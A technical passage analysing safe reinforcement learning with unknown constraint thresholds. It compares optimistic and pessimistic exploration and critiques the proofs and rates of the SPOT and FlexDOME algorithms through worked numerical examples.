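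An optimistic agent takes the new route as long as the safety score of 0.6 meets the optimistic threshold. In world A the optimistic threshold is never above 0.4, so the agent takes the new route on every trip and loses nothing. In world B the optimistic threshold is 0.8 minus the width, and it stays at or below 0.6 until the agent has made 142 visits. Each visit falls short by 0.2, so the total violation is about 28 by the time the agent has enough data to reject the route.

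A more dangerous route would lead to a smaller total violation. If the route falls short by g, the agent needs about 5.64/g² visits to rule it out, and the total violation is about 5.64/g. With a threshold of 1, the shortfall is 0.4, and the agent stops after 36 visits with a violation of about 14. Over 1,000 trips, the violation is largest, at about 75, when the shortfall is about 0.075, which the agent can only just detect by the end of the run. This maximum violation grows with the square root of the number of trips.

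*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves a result of the same form. Its agent uses optimistic estimates of both reward and risk, and it stops choosing an unsafe option after on the order of ln(T)/g² tries.

If each route must be safe on its own, the agent drops the new route after visit 142 and the violation stays at 28. In a CMDP, the limit applies to the expected total under the policy, so the agent may still mix the two routes. In world B, it can take the new route on at most 60% of trips without breaking the limit, because at that share the known route's surplus of 0.4 × 0.3 equals the new route's shortfall of 0.6 × 0.2. The optimistic agent's estimate of the permitted share starts near 100% and is still about 72% at the end of the run. This overestimate adds a violation of about 79, for a total of about 107.

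Under the optimistic rule, a loose confidence width also increases the total violation. With Zuo and He's published constant, the width would be about 6.5/√N, and the agent would need 1,060 visits to rule out always taking the new route. It has only 1,000 trips, so it would take the new route every time and build up a violation of 200.

### Pessimism about the average

The agent can also be pessimistic about the policy as a whole instead of each route. It takes the new route with probability p and the known route otherwise. It chooses the largest p for which the known route's surplus covers the new route's shortfall, using the pessimistic threshold U:

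0.3 × (1 − p) ≥ (U − 0.6) × p.

Before any visits, U is 1, so the largest allowed p is 0.3/0.7, and the agent can take the new route with a probability of about 43% on the first trip. Even if the true threshold were 1, the policy would still meet its constraint on average.

At this fixed share, the agent would reach 142 visits in about 331 trips. It would spend about 189 of those trips on the known route, losing about 57 in reward in world A. It does better than this in A because the pessimistic threshold starts to fall after 16 visits and p rises with each further visit. After about 205 trips, the agent can take the new route every time, and by then it has lost about 19 in reward.

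In world B, p stays at 3/7 (about 43%) for about the first 331 trips and then rises to about 49% by trip 1,000. It never reaches the true limit of 60%, so no policy violates the constraint in expectation.

The table compares the rules' lost reward and strong violation over all 1,000 trips.

| Rule | Reward lost in A | Violation in B | Trips on the new route in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pessimism | 300 | 0 | 0 |
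| Optimism, limit on each route | 0 | 28 | 142 |
| Optimism, limit on the average | 0 | 107 | about 815 |
| Pessimism about the average | 19 | 0 | about 454 |

Pacchiano and colleagues use the same kind of mixture in their proofs. Written in terms of costs, the new option's share is the safe option's slack divided by the difference between the new option's pessimistic cost and the safe option's cost. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also mixes an exploration policy with a safe baseline policy, so that every constraint holds in every episode. If the baseline's share is λ, the agent runs the baseline λ/(1 − λ) times on average before each exploratory episode. In the two-route example, λ starts at 4/7, so the agent initially averages four trips on the known route for every three on the new one.

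### How slack pays for exploration

Each trip on the known route provides 0.3 of slack, which the agent uses to visit the new route. Chen and colleagues describe this approach as "spending the slack". Each visit to the new route uses U − 0.6 of slack, the shortfall that the agent has to allow for. In world A, this amount is 0.4 for each of the first 16 visits and then falls to zero by visit 142, for a total of about 19 units. The agent therefore needs about 63 trips on the known route, each of which earns 0.3 less reward than the new route would have.

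With a slack of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the agent would need about 634 trips on the known route to make the same visits, and it would lose about 190 in reward. With a slack of 0.01, it would need 1,900 trips on the known route and would run out of time. Halving the slack doubles the reward lost while learning, as long as the run is long enough. With no slack, p is zero and the agent is back to strict pessimism.

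The upper bound Pacchiano and colleagues prove for bandits has the same dependence, growing with √T and with (1 − r)/slack, where r is the safe option's reward. They also prove that, for long enough runs, every algorithm has regret of at least order (1 − r)/slack² on some problem. A safe baseline policy that barely meets its constraint therefore helps little with exploration.

The width matters here too. With Zuo and He's constant, the pessimistic agent would lose about 127 in reward in world A instead of 19. It would still be safe in world B, whereas the optimistic agent would have a violation of 200.

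The agent also has to know how much slack it has. If it doesn't, Pacchiano and colleagues have it start by taking only the safe option until it can estimate the slack well enough. For problems with many steps, the methods in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) and *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) also start from a known safe baseline policy. Bura and colleagues say such a policy is necessary if the constraint must hold throughout learning, and warn that a pessimistic penalty alone may prevent the exploration the agent needs.

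*Conservative Bandits* (2016) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which the agent accumulates slack. The agent must keep its total reward above a set fraction of what a default option would have earned. It plays the default until it has enough slack to try something else, and returns to the default when the slack runs low. In the two-route example, two known trips would accumulate 0.6 of slack, enough for one new trip, which would use at most 0.4. The constraint would then hold for the running total but not for each episode's policy.

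### Unsafe trips within a safe average

A rule that is pessimistic about the average still permits individual unsafe trips. In world B, the agent takes the new route on about 454 of 1,000 trips, and each of those trips falls short by 0.2. Yet even the strong violation is zero, because every policy is safe in expectation. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) state in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* that their limit applies to the policy's expected cost, not to the option the agent ends up choosing.

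Chen and colleagues object to this for clinical trials, where giving some patients a placebo doesn't make a harmful dose safe for the others. In their example, one option has a reward of 0.5 and no risk, and the other has a reward of 1 and a risk of 1. If the tolerated average risk is 10%, the best policy chooses the harmful option for a tenth of patients. Because this policy is optimal, the agent keeps following it even after it has learned everything.

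By this standard, the optimistic agent can be safer. If the limit applies to each route, the optimistic agent makes 142 unsafe trips in world B and then stops making them, while the agent that is pessimistic about the average makes more than three times as many and continues.

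## SPOT: learning against pessimistic or optimistic thresholds

In the two-route example, the agent compared safety scores with a threshold before each trip and took only routes that the comparison allowed. Zuo and He's algorithm, SPOT (Stochastic Pessimistic-Optimistic Thresholding), instead uses the estimated threshold to adjust the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty on unsafe behaviour. The penalty shifts the policy a little after each episode. Because SPOT never rules out an action, even in its pessimistic mode, it avoids the trap of strict pessimism, but its episodes can be unsafe.

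Most of SPOT's updates come from OptPrimalDual-CMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that assumes the thresholds are known. Zuo and He add the estimated threshold. They report no experiments, so the evidence for SPOT consists of two theorems.

### One episode, step by step

SPOT starts with a policy that gives every action the same probability and with a multiplier of zero for each constraint. In each episode, it then does the following:

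1. It averages the rewards and safety scores seen at each state-action pair and adds a bonus to both averages. One part of the bonus covers noise in the samples and is of order √(L/N), where N is the visit count and L is a logarithm like the one in the threshold's width. The other part covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities and is of order H√((S + L)/N).
2. It computes the pessimistic threshold (estimate plus width) or the optimistic one (estimate minus width), depending on the mode.
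3. It evaluates the current policy on these estimates, working backwards from the last step. The value of a pair is its own estimate, bonus included, plus the expected value of the next state. SPOT cuts this off at the number of steps left, since no step can add more than 1. This is called truncated policy evaluation. SPOT does it separately for the reward and for each safety score, then combines the results into Q = Q_reward + λ × Q_safety.
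4. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It changes the multiplier from λ to λ + (α_t − Ĝ)/η_λ. Here α_t is the threshold from item 2, Ĝ is the current policy's estimated total safety score, and a larger η_λ makes the changes smaller. If the result is below 0 or above a cap ρ, SPOT uses 0 or ρ instead.
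6. It runs the policy with which the episode began and updates the visit counts and averages.

In the vehicle example, fast driving has a reward of 8 and a safety score of 6, and slow driving has a reward of 5 and a safety score of 9. Suppose the agent knows these values exactly but uses a pessimistic threshold of 8 when the true threshold is 7. With η = 0.1 and 1/η_λ = 0.3, the first eight trips go as follows.

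| Trip | Multiplier | Probability of fast driving | Expected safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 7.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 57% | 7.28 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 64% | 7.09 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 68% | 6.97 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 70% | 6.90 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 70% | 6.89 |
| 7 | 1.61 | 69% | 6.94 |
| 8 | 1.93 | 65% | 7.06 |

The multiplier starts at zero, so the first policy update depends only on reward. The multiplier then rises after every trip because the policy never reaches a safety score of 8, but the policy keeps shifting toward fast driving until the multiplier passes 1. On trips 4 to 7, the policy's safety score falls below even the true threshold. The pessimistic threshold affects the policy only through the multiplier, which takes several trips to build up.

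### The two theorems

Let B be the largest number of states that a single action can lead to, and let C stand for (√B + H)H²SA, which does not grow with the number of episodes T. The constant ρ is the reward gap between the best policy and some policy with slack, divided by that slack. Theorem 2 states that in pessimistic mode, with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward regret ≤ Õ( H²√(SBT) + (1 + mρ)H²√(SAT/γ) + C ),

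weak violation ≤ Õ( (1 + 1/ρ)(H²√(mSBT) + √m C) + mH²√(SAT/γ) ).

Theorem 3 covers optimistic mode, with ρ′ in place of ρ because the slack is now relative to the optimistic threshold:

reward regret ≤ Õ( H²√(SBT) + (1 + mρ′)H²√T + C ),

weak violation ≤ Õ( (1 + 1/ρ′)(H²√(mSBT) + √m C) + mH²√T + H²√(mSAT/γ) ),

leaving out one small term that does not grow with T.

Reward regret and weak violation both grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, as they do when the threshold is known. The terms with B come from learning the transitions, and those with γ from learning the threshold. The optimistic reward bound has no γ term and matches, up to constants, the bound Efroni and colleagues prove for a known threshold. So these bounds suggest that not knowing the threshold increases an optimistic agent's violations but not its reward regret.

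The bounds become informative only in long runs. No agent can lose more than HT in reward, so a reward bound above HT is uninformative. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, one constraint, B = 20, γ = 1 and ρ = ρ′ = 1, the optimistic reward bound would fall below HT after about 75,000 episodes and the pessimistic one after about 190,000, if all the hidden constants and logarithms were 1. The violation bounds cover only weak violation, so safe episodes can still cancel unsafe ones.

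### Where the threshold error enters

The proof bounds the reward regret plus λ times the violation, for any fixed λ between 0 and ρ. Setting λ = 0 gives the reward bound, and setting λ = ρ leads to the violation bound. Zuo and He split the sum into the gap between the current policy and the best one at the current multiplier, the errors in estimating the constraint and the reward, and the error from updating the multiplier.

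The threshold error α_t − α appears twice, once with weight λ_t (the multiplier in episode t) and once with weight −λ. For a single constraint, the two add up to

Σ (λ_t − λ)(α_t − α).

For the reward bound, λ is zero. In optimistic mode, α_t is never above α and λ_t is never negative, so no summand is positive and the proof can drop the whole sum. An optimistic threshold may require too little safety, but it never makes the agent give up reward for safety it doesn't need.

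In pessimistic mode, each summand is between zero and 2ρ times the threshold's total width over the episode. The width for a state-action pair shrinks like H/√N, where N is the pair's visit count, and 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. Summing over all pairs and steps therefore gives a bound of order H²√(SAT). Zuo and He divide by γ inside the root because the window holds fewer samples than the full history.

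### The claimed trade-off

Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic thresholds lead to fewer violations and more reward regret than a known threshold, and that optimistic thresholds have the opposite effect. Their formulas support the claim that pessimism increases reward regret. Pessimism multiplies the term (1 + mρ)H²√T by √(SA/γ), which is a factor of 10 for 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 1 if ρ is the same in both modes. But ρ tends to be larger in pessimistic mode because a stricter threshold leaves less slack. With the vehicle's threshold at 8, slow driving has a slack of 1 and ρ is 2, while an optimistic threshold of 6 gives a slack of 3 and a ρ′ of 0.67.

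The formulas don't support the claim about violations. The next table gives the coefficient of H²√T in each bound for the same problem as before, with all hidden constants and logarithms set to 1. The first row uses the bounds of Efroni and colleagues.

| Threshold | Reward regret, 1 constraint | Weak violation, 1 constraint | Reward regret, 4 constraints | Weak violation, 4 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
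| Known | 20 | 41 | 20 | 84 |
| Optimistic | 22 | 51 | 25 | 104 |
| Pessimistic | 40 | 50 | 70 | 120 |

With one constraint, the pessimistic and optimistic modes have almost the same violation bound. With four constraints, the pessimistic bound is larger, because its threshold term grows with the number of constraints m, while the optimistic bound's threshold term grows mostly with √m. Both bounds are higher than the bound for a known threshold.

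This looks like a weakness of the proof more than of pessimism. The violation bound sets λ = ρ, so λ_t − λ is never positive. Under pessimism α_t − α is never negative, so the sum in the previous section is at most zero and the threshold error should vanish from the bound. But Zuo and He bound the error's two appearances separately, keeping the one that raises the bound and dropping the one that would lower it. If they had kept both, the pessimistic violation bound for one constraint would be about the same as with a known threshold, and the trade-off would be visible in the formulas. With several constraints, some of the error would remain because the multipliers of the other constraints contribute their own.

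Even with that repair, the theorems could not show that one mode is safer than the other. An upper bound limits how badly an algorithm can do, and either mode's bound may be far from its actual performance. Showing that strictness unavoidably worsens performance requires a lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

Such a result exists for known thresholds. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) considers an agent that can sample any state-action pair, and proves that finding a near-optimal policy is inherently harder when the policy must not violate the constraint at all than when small violations are acceptable. A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy look unsafe. If the agent rejects that policy, it can lose much more reward than the size of the error, around H/ζ times as much with slack ζ. To come within ε of the best reward, the agent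 must therefore estimate the cost to within about εζ/H, so the number of samples grows with the square of H/ζ.

The same factor separates the episode counts for small and for zero violation in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. For the vehicle, with a horizon of 10 and a slack of 2, zero violation would take about 25 times as many episodes as small violations. The count for small violations matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems, and the count for zero violation matches the 2022 lower bound once its discount factor is converted into a horizon. These results concern the policy the agent returns at the end, so they don't show how many violations SPOT's two modes cause during learning.

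### The blended threshold

Zuo and He also propose a compromise between the two modes, with a parameter τ between 0 and 1:

α_τ = τ × (optimistic threshold) + (1 − τ) × (pessimistic threshold).

This equals the estimate plus (1 − 2τ) times the width. For an estimate of 7 and a width of 0.5, τ = 0 gives 7.5, τ = 0.25 gives 7.25, τ = 0.5 gives 7, and τ = 1 gives 6.5.

The theorems cover only τ = 0 and τ = 1. Zuo and He don't carry out the extension to other values but call it straightforward, and they are probably right. If the true threshold lies within the confidence interval, the blended threshold is at most 2(1 − τ) widths too high and at most 2τ widths too low. The first limit controls the threshold error in the reward bound. For one constraint, the second limit controls the threshold error in the violation bound, provided the proof keeps the helpful term. The amount each mode adds to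 the bounds would then shrink in proportion as τ moves towards the other mode, and both bounds would stay of order √T.

### Optimistic scores against a pessimistic threshold

In pessimistic mode, SPOT is pessimistic only about the threshold. It still overestimates the safety score to encourage exploration, which counteracts the stricter threshold. Suppose fast driving has a true safety score of 6, but SPOT estimates 7.6 and compares that with a pessimistic threshold of 7.5. SPOT then records a surplus of 0.1 and lowers the multiplier, although the true score is 1 below the true threshold.

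Zuo and He don't specify the constants that determine which of the two adjustments is larger. At a single pair, the threshold's width is 2H√(L/N) and the bonus for unknown transitions is of order H√((S + L)/N). If the constant in the bonus is 1, the bonus is larger than the width whenever S exceeds 3L, or more than about 60 states when L is near 20. In larger problems, SPOT's pessimistic mode may therefore be optimistic overall until the agent has collected a lot of data.

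Other algorithms also combine optimistic costs with a stricter limit, but they choose the margin to offset the optimism. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* underestimates costs and subtracts a gap from the known budget when the final policy must not violate it. When no safe policy is known, Liu and colleagues use a margin that shrinks over the episodes, and prove that the violation stays bounded however long the run. SPOT's margin is the width of the threshold estimate, so it covers only errors in the threshold.

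### The Slater condition early in learning

Theorem 2 assumes that some policy exceeds the pessimistic threshold by some margin. This can't be true at the start, when the pessimistic threshold is H, because no policy can score more than H in total.

The problem can last a long time. The vehicle needs about 1,900 visits before slow driving can meet the pessimistic threshold, assuming each sample is a reading for the whole trip. If each of the ten steps has its own threshold, the ten widths must add up to less than 2, or less than 0.2 per step. That requires about 191,000 visits to each pair along the way, but the run has only 10,000 trips.

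When the condition first holds, ρ is still very large. A width of 1.9 leaves slow driving a slack of 0.1, so ρ is 2/0.1 = 20. Also, only visits to the pairs that the safe policy uses matter, and the agent may rarely reach those pairs if it prefers other actions.

SPOT itself keeps running in the meantime, because the multiplier update works whether or not any policy meets the threshold. The theorem probably also holds under a weaker assumption. The proof needs ρ as a cap on the multiplier, and one lemma requires the cap to be at least twice the optimal multiplier for the true threshold. Such a cap exists if some policy has slack relative to the true threshold. Zuo and colleagues state the condition in this form for their later algorithm, FlexDOME.

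The lemma requires ρ to be twice as large as its definition makes it. With the true threshold, the vehicle's ρ equals the optimal multiplier, 1. Under a cap of 1, slow driving could never be worth more than fast driving, so the probability of fast driving would never fall. If it rose above two thirds, every later trip would be unsafe. Doubling the cap solves this and changes only the constants in the bounds. But someone still has to supply the cap before learning starts, and it depends on the best reward and the slack, neither of which the agent knows.

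### From many thresholds to one limit

SPOT's estimator produces a separate threshold for every state, action and step, but the multiplier update needs one number per constraint. Zuo and He don't define how to combine the thresholds into one. In their proof, they add up the thresholds of the state-action pairs the agent visits. A trip along strict roads would then have to reach a higher total than a trip along lenient ones.

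SPOT's policy update doesn't fit this interpretation, because Q includes the safety scores but not the thresholds. Leaving them out matters a great deal if thresholds depend on the action, but makes no difference if every policy faces the same total threshold, because subtracting the same amount from every action's value leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

In world B of the two-route example, the new route has a reward of 0.7, a safety score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8. The known route has a reward of 0.4 and a surplus of 0.3, so suppose that its safety score is 0.5 and its threshold is 0.2. Once its estimates are accurate, SPOT values the new route at 0.7 + 0.6λ and the known route at 0.4 + 0.5λ. The new route has the higher value for every multiplier λ, and raising λ widens the gap. The policy therefore moves towards taking the new route every time, with a shortfall of 0.2 per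 trip. In both modes, the violation grows in proportion to T, which the √T bounds are supposed to rule out.

The contradiction arises because the proof uses the same true threshold for the current policy and the best policy. If thresholds depend on the route, the two policies have different total thresholds, and the proof omits this difference. The theorems hold only if the total threshold is the same for all policies, or if the algorithm changes.

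If SPOT subtracts each threshold from the matching safety score, the new route has a value of 0.7 − 0.2λ and the known route has a value of 0.4 + 0.3λ. The known route has the higher value once the multiplier λ exceeds 0.6.

### An unknown threshold as an unknown cost

This correction also turns the problem into a more familiar one. Let g be the mean safety score of a state-action pair at some step, α its mean threshold, and u = g − α. Let q be the probability that the policy reaches the pair at that step. The expected total score minus the expected total threshold is

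Σ q g − Σ q α = Σ q (g − α) = Σ q u,

where the sums run over all states, actions and steps. The policy is safe if this is at least zero. On every visit, the agent gets a sample of the score and a sample of the threshold, and subtracting one from the other gives a sample of u. So there is just one unknown signal, u, and its limit is known to be zero. This is an ordinary CMDP with an unknown cost.

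To fit the constraint into the usual format, suppose threshold samples lie between 0 and 1. Then u lies between −1 and 1, and v = (1 + u)/2 lies between 0 and 1. The constraint now requires the expected total of v to be at least H/2. Existing algorithms for unknown costs, including Efroni and colleagues', apply directly, and a violation measured in v is half its original size. If threshold samples can be as high as H, the factor is H + 1 instead of 2. Merging the two signals loses no accuracy, because Hoeffding's inequality gives their difference a width equal to the sum of the two separate widths.

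*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* uses the same idea to set its threshold to zero. It multiplies a cost t steps ahead by β^t, for some β below 1. Subtracting (1 − β)d from the cost at every step therefore lowers the total discounted cost by d, which turns a threshold of d into one of 0. A human label of "safe" then works like a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose cost equals the threshold.

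The reduction makes stronger guarantees available. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, study costs between −1 and 1 with a limit of zero, which is the form α − g takes. They prove bounds of order √T for both reward regret and strong violation, without the Slater condition. Their multiplier increases by the estimated violation after an unsafe episode and stays the same after a safe one, so safe episodes don't cancel unsafe ones. For thresholds between 0 and 1 that add up along the path, this is a better safety guarantee than SPOT's, but the algorithm takes more computation because it solves two optimisation problems over occupancy measures in each episode.

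Zhu and colleagues also allow costs that change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, which could represent a changing threshold. But the agent then sees the costs of all pairs after each episode, including those it did not visit. They also compare the agent with the best policy that is safe in every episode, which may collect much less reward than the best policy for the current threshold.

The reduction fails if the requirement for a trip isn't the sum of the thresholds along it. For example, if the strictest road sets the requirement for the whole trip, the requirement is the maximum of the thresholds, and subtracting a fixed amount at each pair cannot reproduce it. The agent's state would have to include the strictest threshold so far.

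It also fails if the policy must meet the threshold that actually occurs, rather than the mean. Suppose the threshold is 6 on clear days and 8 on foggy ones, each equally likely, and the agent can't tell in advance which it will be. A policy with a safety score of 7 meets the mean threshold but falls short half the time. Zuo and He define a separate set of safe policies for each possible outcome of the random thresholds, but their estimator estimates the mean, so SPOT wouldn't handle this case either.

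### The case for a separate threshold

Zuo and He argue that existing methods assume known thresholds, which may not be available in practice. They note that extreme weather, poor visibility or an unexpected incident can make it unclear how much distance a vehicle should keep, even on a familiar road. They describe SPOT as the first reinforcement learning algorithm with guarantees when even the thresholds are unknown. The reduction weakens that claim for additive thresholds, since an algorithm for unknown costs could handle them. The setting is still worth studying, because merging the score and the threshold into one signal discards information about where each number came from.

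Estimating safety scores and thresholds separately helps when they change at different times. A new traffic law, for example, can change the threshold overnight without changing how a vehicle brakes. An agent with separate estimates can then drop its old threshold samples and keep years of safety scores. SPOT does roughly this by using a window for thresholds and the full history for everything else. With a single merged signal, the agent would have to drop both or keep both. Separate estimates also help when the two kinds of sample arrive separately, such as when a regulator issues guidance once a week.

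The largest potential gain comes from thresholds that many pairs share. If the same requirement applies on every road, each step of each trip provides a sample of it. Over 10,000 trips of ten steps, the agent gets 100,000 samples of one number, compared with an average of 100 for each of 100 pairs at a given step. An agent that learns only the merged signal must learn the shared requirement separately for each pair. SPOT also keeps a separate threshold record for each pair, so it misses this gain, while FlexDOME pools all the samples into one estimate.

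## FlexDOME: one shared threshold and a shrinking safety margin

Zuo and colleagues designed FlexDOME (Flexible safety Domain Optimization via Margin-regularized Exploration) for thresholds that all state-action pairs share. Like SPOT, it adjusts a policy and a Lagrange multiplier after every episode, but the two differ in how they estimate the threshold and in what makes them conservative.

### One average for all samples

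In FlexDOME's setting, each constraint has a single threshold α that doesn't depend on the state or the action. The agent receives a sample of α at every step, and all the samples come from one fixed distribution with mean α. After t episodes it has tH samples, each between 0 and H, and it averages them all. Hoeffding's inequality, with a union bound over m constraints and T episodes, gives a width of

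√( H ln(2mT/δ) / (2t) ).

For H = 10, one constraint, 10,000 episodes and a failure probability of 5%, this is about 8/√t. The table compares it with SPOT's published width for a problem with 20 states and 5 actions.

| Episodes | Pooled width | SPOT, pair visited in every episode | SPOT, average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 8.7 |

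Even for a pair that the agent visits in every episode, the pooled width is about 11 times smaller. A factor of 3.2 comes from having ten samples per episode instead of one, and the rest comes from a tighter constant and a smaller union bound. In the vehicle example, where the threshold is 7 and the safest policy scores 9, the width falls below 2 after 17 trips, compared with 1,912 visits for SPOT.

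Visit counts no longer affect the threshold estimate, so the agent doesn't have to take a dangerous action to learn how strict the requirement is. The counts still matter for estimating rewards, safety scores and transitions. Pooling also removes the need to combine many thresholds into one limit, because each sample measures the threshold for the whole trip.

The formula assumes that samples within a trip are independent. If a roadside system issues one reading per trip and the agent sees it ten times, only t of the 10t samples collected over t trips are independent. The correct width is then √10 times larger, or about 2.5 after 100 trips.

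Pooling ignores variation between roads, which Zuo and He wanted to allow for. Suppose one route has a threshold of 0.2, and another has a threshold of 0.8 but a safety score of only 0.6. An agent that divides its trips equally between them gets a pooled threshold of 0.5, so the second route looks safe even though its score is below its own threshold. The estimate also depends on which routes the agent chooses, since more trips on the first route lower it.

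The other is change over time. In the earlier example, where the threshold rises from 5 to 7 halfway through 10,000 trips, the pooled average ends at 6, as SPOT's full-history estimate does, but its width is only 0.08.

### A margin in place of a pessimistic threshold

FlexDOME uses the plain average as its threshold, without moving it up or down by a confidence width. For caution, it adds a separate safety margin M_t and aims for

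G(π) ≥ α + M_t.

Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the margin shrinks as t^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. Its schedule is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on visit counts. The margin has to cover more than the error in the threshold, because FlexDOME, like SPOT, overestimates safety scores, and its policy takes time to adjust.

A margin lowers the reward. In the vehicle example, a margin of 0.5 raises the threshold from 7 to 7.5, so the best policy drives fast on half of its trips instead of two thirds and earns 6.5 instead of 7. With a fixed margin, like the one in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, this much reward would be lost in every episode. Müller and colleagues suggest a fixed margin that is smaller for longer runs, to make most episodes strictly safe. With their bound, it would be of order T^(−1/28), which is still 0.67 for T =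 80,000 episodes if the constant is 1. FlexDOME's margin shrinks during the run, so the average reward lost per episode tends to zero.

### Why the margin needs regularisation

A margin alone doesn't prevent unsafe episodes if the policy keeps alternating between unsafe and safe ones. In the earlier vehicle example, raising the threshold from 7 to 7.5 changes the cycle from two fast trips and one slow trip to one of each. Each fast trip scores 6, so half of all trips fall short of the true threshold by 1, and the strong violation still grows in proportion to T.

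FlexDOME therefore adds Müller and colleagues' two terms to the Lagrangian: τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and τ/2 times the squared multiplier. With these terms, the policy and multiplier can settle at a single point instead of circling it. If the multiplier λ settles strictly between zero and its cap, the policy's safety score is

G(π) = α + M − τλ.

Regularisation replaces the swings with a steady shortfall of τλ, which the margin must offset. With τ = 0.5 and no margin, the vehicle's policy settles at driving fast on about 80% of trips, with a safety score of 6.6. A margin of 0.44 raises the score to exactly 7. With τ = 0.1, a margin of 0.1 is enough, so the margin and the regularisation can shrink together.

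Müller and colleagues saw the same swings in simulations of random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety were almost opposites. The unregularised algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the regularised algorithm's swings died down. Changing the learning rate altered how often the unregularised algorithm swung but not how far. The unregularised algorithm still did better than the regularised one on weak regret.

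In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared regularised and unregularised learning over 30 runs on another small artificial problem. Regularisation again reduced the swings substantially.

### Keeping the margin above the errors

Earlier methods with shrinking margins, such as Liu and colleagues', compare the total margin over a run with the total error. This is enough to bound weak violation, but for strong violation the margin must exceed the error in every episode.

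Zuo and colleagues set the step size to t^(−5/6) and the regularisation τ to t^(−1/6). They then bound four sources of error in episode t:

| Source of error | Rate at which it shrinks |
|---|---|
| The starting policy and multiplier | t^(−1/2) |
| Finite step size | t^(−1/3) |
| Unknown transitions, scores and threshold | t^(−1/6) |
| Regularisation | t^(−1/6) |

The third rate is slower than the t^(−1/2) at which estimation errors usually shrink. The proof tracks the squared distance from the current policy and multiplier to the point where they would settle. It bounds the effect of estimation errors on this squared distance by the step size, t^(−5/6), times the total estimation error so far, which is of order t^(1/2). The product is of order t^(−1/3), so the distance itself is of order t^(−1/6).

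A step size that shrinks faster would reduce this error. But the product of step size and regularisation can't shrink faster than 1/t, or the influence of the starting policy would never disappear. Faster-shrinking steps therefore require regularisation that shrinks more slowly. With regularisation t^(−b) and step size t^(−(1−b)), the two errors are of order t^(−b) and t^(−(1/2−b)/2), which shrink at the same rate when b = 1/6.

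The margin also shrinks as t^(−1/6), so it eventually exceeds any error that shrinks faster. To exceed an error that shrinks at the same rate, it needs a large enough constant. Suppose the error is 10t^(−1/3) and the margin is t^(−1/6). The error is larger until episode 1,000,000, and from then on the bound on violation is zero. The total violation is therefore at most about 30,000, however long the run continues. If the margin shrank as t^(−1/2) instead, it would always be smaller than the error.

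FlexDOME's strong violation is near-constant in the sense that the theorem bounds it by Õ(1), which doesn't grow with T except possibly through logarithms. The tradeoff is a larger strong reward regret, which counts only episodes that earn less than the best safe policy. Summing t^(−1/6) over T episodes gives about 1.2 × T^(5/6), so this regret is of order T^(5/6). For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, whereas √T is 1,000.

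The proof has a gap, however. The point where the policy and multiplier would settle moves from one episode to the next because the margin and regularisation both shrink. Zuo and colleagues bound the distance from the updated policy to the old point, then use that bound for the distance to the new one. Müller and colleagues avoid this problem because they keep the regularisation fixed throughout a run. If the point moves in proportion to the changes in margin and regularisation, which the published proof doesn't establish, the missing error should also be of order t^(−1/6), and a larger margin could cover it.

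### Comparison with earlier rates

FlexDOME is among the algorithms with last-iterate guarantees, which apply to the policy from the final episode instead of an average over all episodes. These guarantees matter when someone deploys a single policy after training. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno et al., 2024) proves a bound on the number of episodes whose error exceeds any chosen level. Its algorithm, UOpt-RPGPD, is one of the baselines for FlexDOME.

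The next table combines the regret rates that Zuo and colleagues report with the episode counts that Tran and colleagues compiled. The episode counts are for a final policy within ε of the best reward and within ε of meeting the constraints.

| Method | Strong reward regret | Strong violation | Episodes needed | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | ε^(−14) | 16,384 times |
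| Kitamura and colleagues | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | ε^(−7) | 128 times |
| FlexDOME | T^(5/6) | near-constant | ε^(−6) | 64 times |
| Tran and colleagues, reusing old data | not given | not given | ε^(−6) | 64 times |
| Lower bound | – | – | ε^(−2) | 4 times |

FlexDOME improves the exponent in the reward rate only slightly, from 6/7 to 5/6, but the change in the violation rate is much larger. Tran and colleagues match FlexDOME's episode count without building a model of the transitions, and their method extends to problems with too many states to list.

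Zuo and colleagues also state a stronger last-iterate theorem, in which the violation reaches exactly zero after about ε^(−4) updates. Its proof assumes the agent already knows the model, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that estimate the model from visit counts.

Methods without last-iterate guarantees have better rates for reward regret. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends Zhu and colleagues' √T rates for reward regret and strong violation to problems whose rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. As in their method, safe episodes do not offset violations in the multiplier.

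### How long the early phase lasts

The near-constant bound hides a very large constant. The published margin is

M_t = (18/5) √(H³C_B) × t^(−1/6) × (ln(4SAHt/δ))^(1/4),

where, for slack ξ,

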